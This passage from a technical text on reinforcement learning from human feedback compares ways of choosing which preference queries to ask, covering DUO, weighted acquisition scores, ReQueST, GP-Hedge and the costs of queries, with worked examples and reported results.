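BAL-PM combines two criteria. A system that also wants queries about current behaviour has to combine three, and one way is to apply them one after another. Feng, Jiang and colleagues, in *DUO*, presented in 2025, built such a sequence on top of PEBBLE. It has four steps:

1. Sample trajectories that the current policy would be likely to produce.
2. Cut them into clips, pair the clips at random, and discard any pair for which all three reward models favour the same clip.
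3. Rank the remaining pairs by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability that the first clip wins, and keep the top ones.
4. Group those into clusters and ask only the pair nearest the centre of each cluster.

In its first step, DUO adds up the log-probabilities that the current policy gives to the actions in each trajectory. It then samples trajectories in proportion to how far their totals lie above the average. If four trajectories have totals of −100, −150, −250 and −300, the average is −200, so DUO draws the first with probability 2/3, the second with probability 1/3, and the last two never. Hu and colleagues kept the latest trajectories instead, whereas DUO can also use an old trajectory if the current policy would still behave that way.

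The third step measures epistemic uncertainty by the length of an interval rather than by variance or information gain, because three predictions are too few to estimate the shape of a distribution. The interval length is 0.90 for query B, 0.60 for D and F, and 0.49 for E.

The fourth step represents each query as a list of predicted reward differences, one for each moment of the two clips. Feng and colleagues chose this over comparing the states shown because many failures look different but are equally bad, and selecting for visual variety could waste queries on them. However, two queries can have the same predicted differences for different reasons, such as speed in one and care in the other. The system picks the number of clusters automatically, so it asks fewer questions in a round when the candidates are similar.

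Feng and colleagues tested DUO with simulated answers on three walking and running tasks and four robot-arm tasks, with five runs of each. DUO beat PEBBLE and four of PEBBLE's successors on most tasks but finished slightly behind Hu and colleagues' method on one running task. On the door-opening task, all the methods ended with about the same success rate, but DUO used about 2,760 answers while the others used nearly their whole budget.

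DUO led partly because its last filter selects fewer queries each round, so the same budget lasts further into training, when the policy is better. When Feng and colleagues stretched the other methods' schedules to match, on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, every method improved but DUO still led. They also report that removing any one of DUO's components made the results worse, so uncertainty alone wasn't responsible for the gains. In a small test, one human user answered 150 queries each from DUO and PEBBLE to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. The robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand up. This result is mainly illustrative, because it comes from a single user who already knew the task.

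A sequence of filters doesn't need its criteria to be on a common scale, but it also can't let a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. If three reward models give the first clip in a pair a 99%, 95% and 55% chance of winning, the second step discards the pair because all three chances are above 50%, even though the estimates span an interval of 0.44. The first step can also discard the only clip of a robot using a tray before any later step evaluates it.

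### One weighted score

A weighted score allows such trade-offs. Cercola and colleagues choose the first response by drawing a reward function from their Laplace posterior and taking the response it rates highest. They then score every possible rival on two criteria: how strong the rival is, and how uncertain the model is about whether it would lose. Since the two scores have different units, the method subtracts the average from each and divides by the standard deviation across the candidates:

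$$J_\alpha = \alpha\,\frac{S_{\text{strong}}-\text{mean}}{\text{s.d.}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{S_{\text{uncertain}}-\text{mean}}{\text{s.d.}}$$

The next table applies this to three rivals.

| Rival | Strength | Variance | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.7 | 0.01 | **0.93** | −0.22 | −1.37 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.46 | **0.43** | 0.39 |
| R | 0.2 | 0.05 | −1.39 | −0.20 | **0.98** |

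Selecting on strength alone gives P, and selecting on uncertainty alone gives R, which is probably a poor response. Weighting the two equally gives Q, which is nearly the best on both criteria.

It is less clear that mixing helps in practice. In 38 trials on a standard two-dimensional test function, Cercola and colleagues found that $\alpha = 0.5$ needed the fewest queries. In the language-model experiment, a 70-million-parameter reward model learned from 1,400 answers given by another reward model instead of people. The next table shows the trained model's accuracy on new comparisons.

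| Selection | 1,400 answers (mean of three runs) | 3,500 answers (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.561 | 0.549 |
| $\alpha = 0$ | 0.596 | 0.587 |
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.585 | 0.589 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| $\alpha = 0.8$ | 0.577 | 0.615 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 0.593 | 0.635 |

Every setting beat random pairs. But with 1,400 answers, the even mix was ahead of pure uncertainty by only 0.001, and the two other mixtures did worse than either extreme. With 3,500 answers, choosing strong rivals did best. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration matters less once the reward model has seen more data. That is plausible, but a single run isn't enough to establish it, particularly because the random baseline scored lower with 3,500 answers than with 1,400.

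If the explanation is right, no fixed weight can be right throughout training. They name an adaptive weight as future work.

### Several scores side by side

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid weights by running several acquisition functions in parallel. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then uses that model to invent trajectories, so the robot can ask about a crash without having one. In each round, it synthesises one trajectory for each of four purposes:

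- High uncertainty: the reward models disagree about it.
- High predicted reward: the system believes it is excellent. If the belief is wrong, the answer exposes a flaw that the policy would otherwise have exploited.
- Low predicted reward: the system believes it is dangerous. Such behaviour is rare in ordinary data, so the reward model has few examples of it.
- High novelty: it is far from everything the person has already labelled.

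The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. To measure uncertainty, Reddy and colleagues average the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each reward model's prediction from the ensemble's mean prediction. This average equals the information gain computed with the entropy shortcut, although they present the two as different measures.

The high-reward queries can expose mistakes that all the reward models share, which disagreement scores miss. In a navigation task with a goal and a trap, the first training data showed good states only at the goal, up and to the right of the start. The reward model therefore predicted even higher rewards further in that direction. The high-reward queries showed states in the upper-right corner, and the error disappeared after the simulated user labelled them neutral.

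To test each score's contribution, Reddy and colleagues removed the scores one at a time in three domains, with three runs of each. In navigation, only removing the uncertainty queries made the results worse. In a car-racing game with image inputs, removing the low-reward queries hurt most, because the system then had too few examples of driving off the road. The handwritten-digit test used only uncertainty and novelty. Both helped at first, but the novelty queries became repetitive, and removing them later improved the results.

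Choosing queries with all four scores led to faster learning than sampling them at random from the same model of the environment in all three domains. In the navigation and digit tasks, ordinary queries about real experience did as well as queries about invented trajectories, or better, when test conditions matched training conditions. Invented trajectories worked better when the robot started near the trap, a place it had seldom or never visited in training.

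*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used ReQueST with human contractors in a three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples near a cliff edge. It kept only the high-reward and low-reward queries. Contractors first drew reward curves for 500 clips of random behaviour, then for 200 synthesised clips, half with high predicted reward and half with low. The agent ate two of the three apples on average and committed 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts during training than ordinary reinforcement learning. The system worked without uncertainty or novelty queries, but the paper didn't test whether adding them would have helped.

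### Learning which score to trust

A portfolio that divides queries equally among acquisition functions wastes queries if one function is unsuitable. GP-Hedge, which Hoffman and colleagues introduced in 2011 and Daniel and colleagues tried on their simulated arm, adjusts the shares as it learns by treating the choice of function as a bandit problem. It finds each function's top-scoring candidate, picks one function with probability proportional to $e^{\eta G}$, where $G$ is that function's total credit so far, and queries its candidate. After the answer, every function, including those not picked, receives credit equal to the updated model's predicted value for its own candidate.

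With $\eta = 1$ and credits of 2, 1 and 0, the three functions have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A function with low credit can still be chosen, so it can regain credit if circumstances change, as they did for novelty in the digits task.

Assigning credit is the difficult part. Bayesian optimisation seeks high values, so the nominee's value is a fair measure of success. A reward-learning query is useful if its answer improves the reward model or the policy, which may become visible only many answers later. Crediting predicted reward would also eliminate ReQueST's low-reward queries, whose nominees are bad by design. A designer could instead credit the drop in prediction error on a fixed set of human comparisons, but those comparisons also need labels, and the drop after one small batch would be mostly noise.

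### What a query costs

All of these methods treat queries as equally expensive. Their costs can differ in the time the person takes to answer, the time they wait for the question to appear, and the computing needed to generate and score the candidates. A simple rule for taking this into account is to ask the query with the highest

$$\frac{\text{expected benefit}}{\text{answering time} + \text{waiting time} + \text{computing}}$$

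with everything in the denominator converted to the same unit, such as money. If B takes 15 seconds to answer and F takes 4, F yields 0.070 bits per second and B only 0.048, so F should come first although B is more informative.

The same ratio helps to decide whether to use an acquisition function at all. Suppose a random query and a chosen query each take $t$ seconds to answer, but the person must wait another $w$ seconds for the chosen one. Choosing is worthwhile only if the chosen query has more than $1 + w/t$ times the benefit of the random one, so a score that is fast to compute is preferable when answers are quick. With a one-minute wait, the chosen query must be more than 13 times as useful if the answer takes 5 seconds, but only about 3% more useful if the answer takes half an hour.

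Robotics researchers first used batches to shorten the wait between queries. Bıyık and Sadigh report that synthesising queries one at a time took 79 to 189 seconds per query, depending on the task, while their batch methods took about 4 to 6. If a person needs 5 seconds to answer, a query chosen individually would have to be roughly 8 to 22 times as useful as one from a batch to be worth the extra time. In the 2024 tests, the times were 36 to 146 seconds against about 3 or 4. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the slower method searched a continuous space and the batch methods chose from pairs sampled in advance. Both papers acknowledge this but argue that updating the beliefs after every answer would still be slow.

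At an average of 4 seconds per query, the person also waits about 40 seconds before each batch of ten, unless the system prepares the next batch while they are answering. Larger batches require fewer updates, but the system chooses more queries without the latest answers. Since the first answers change the system's beliefs most, both papers suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later.

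Computing time matters less when nobody is waiting, but a slow selector must still bring some benefit. The selector of Oh and colleagues made each training cycle 20.2 times as long and had no advantage over choosing pairs at random. A common way to save time is to apply a fast score first and use the slower one only on the candidates that score best, as Biyik and colleagues do when they reduce 500,000 candidates to 200 before comparing them with one another.

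Other parts of a system may take more human time than the queries. In the apple-collecting experiment, Rahtz and colleagues needed 10 person-hours for the reward curves and 160 person-hours of careful exploration to train the model of the environment, so even a perfect acquisition function could have saved less than 6% of the human time. Reddy and colleagues point out that later tasks in the same environment can reuse that model. If ten tasks shared it and each needed 10 hours of labels, labeling would take 100 of the 260 total hours.
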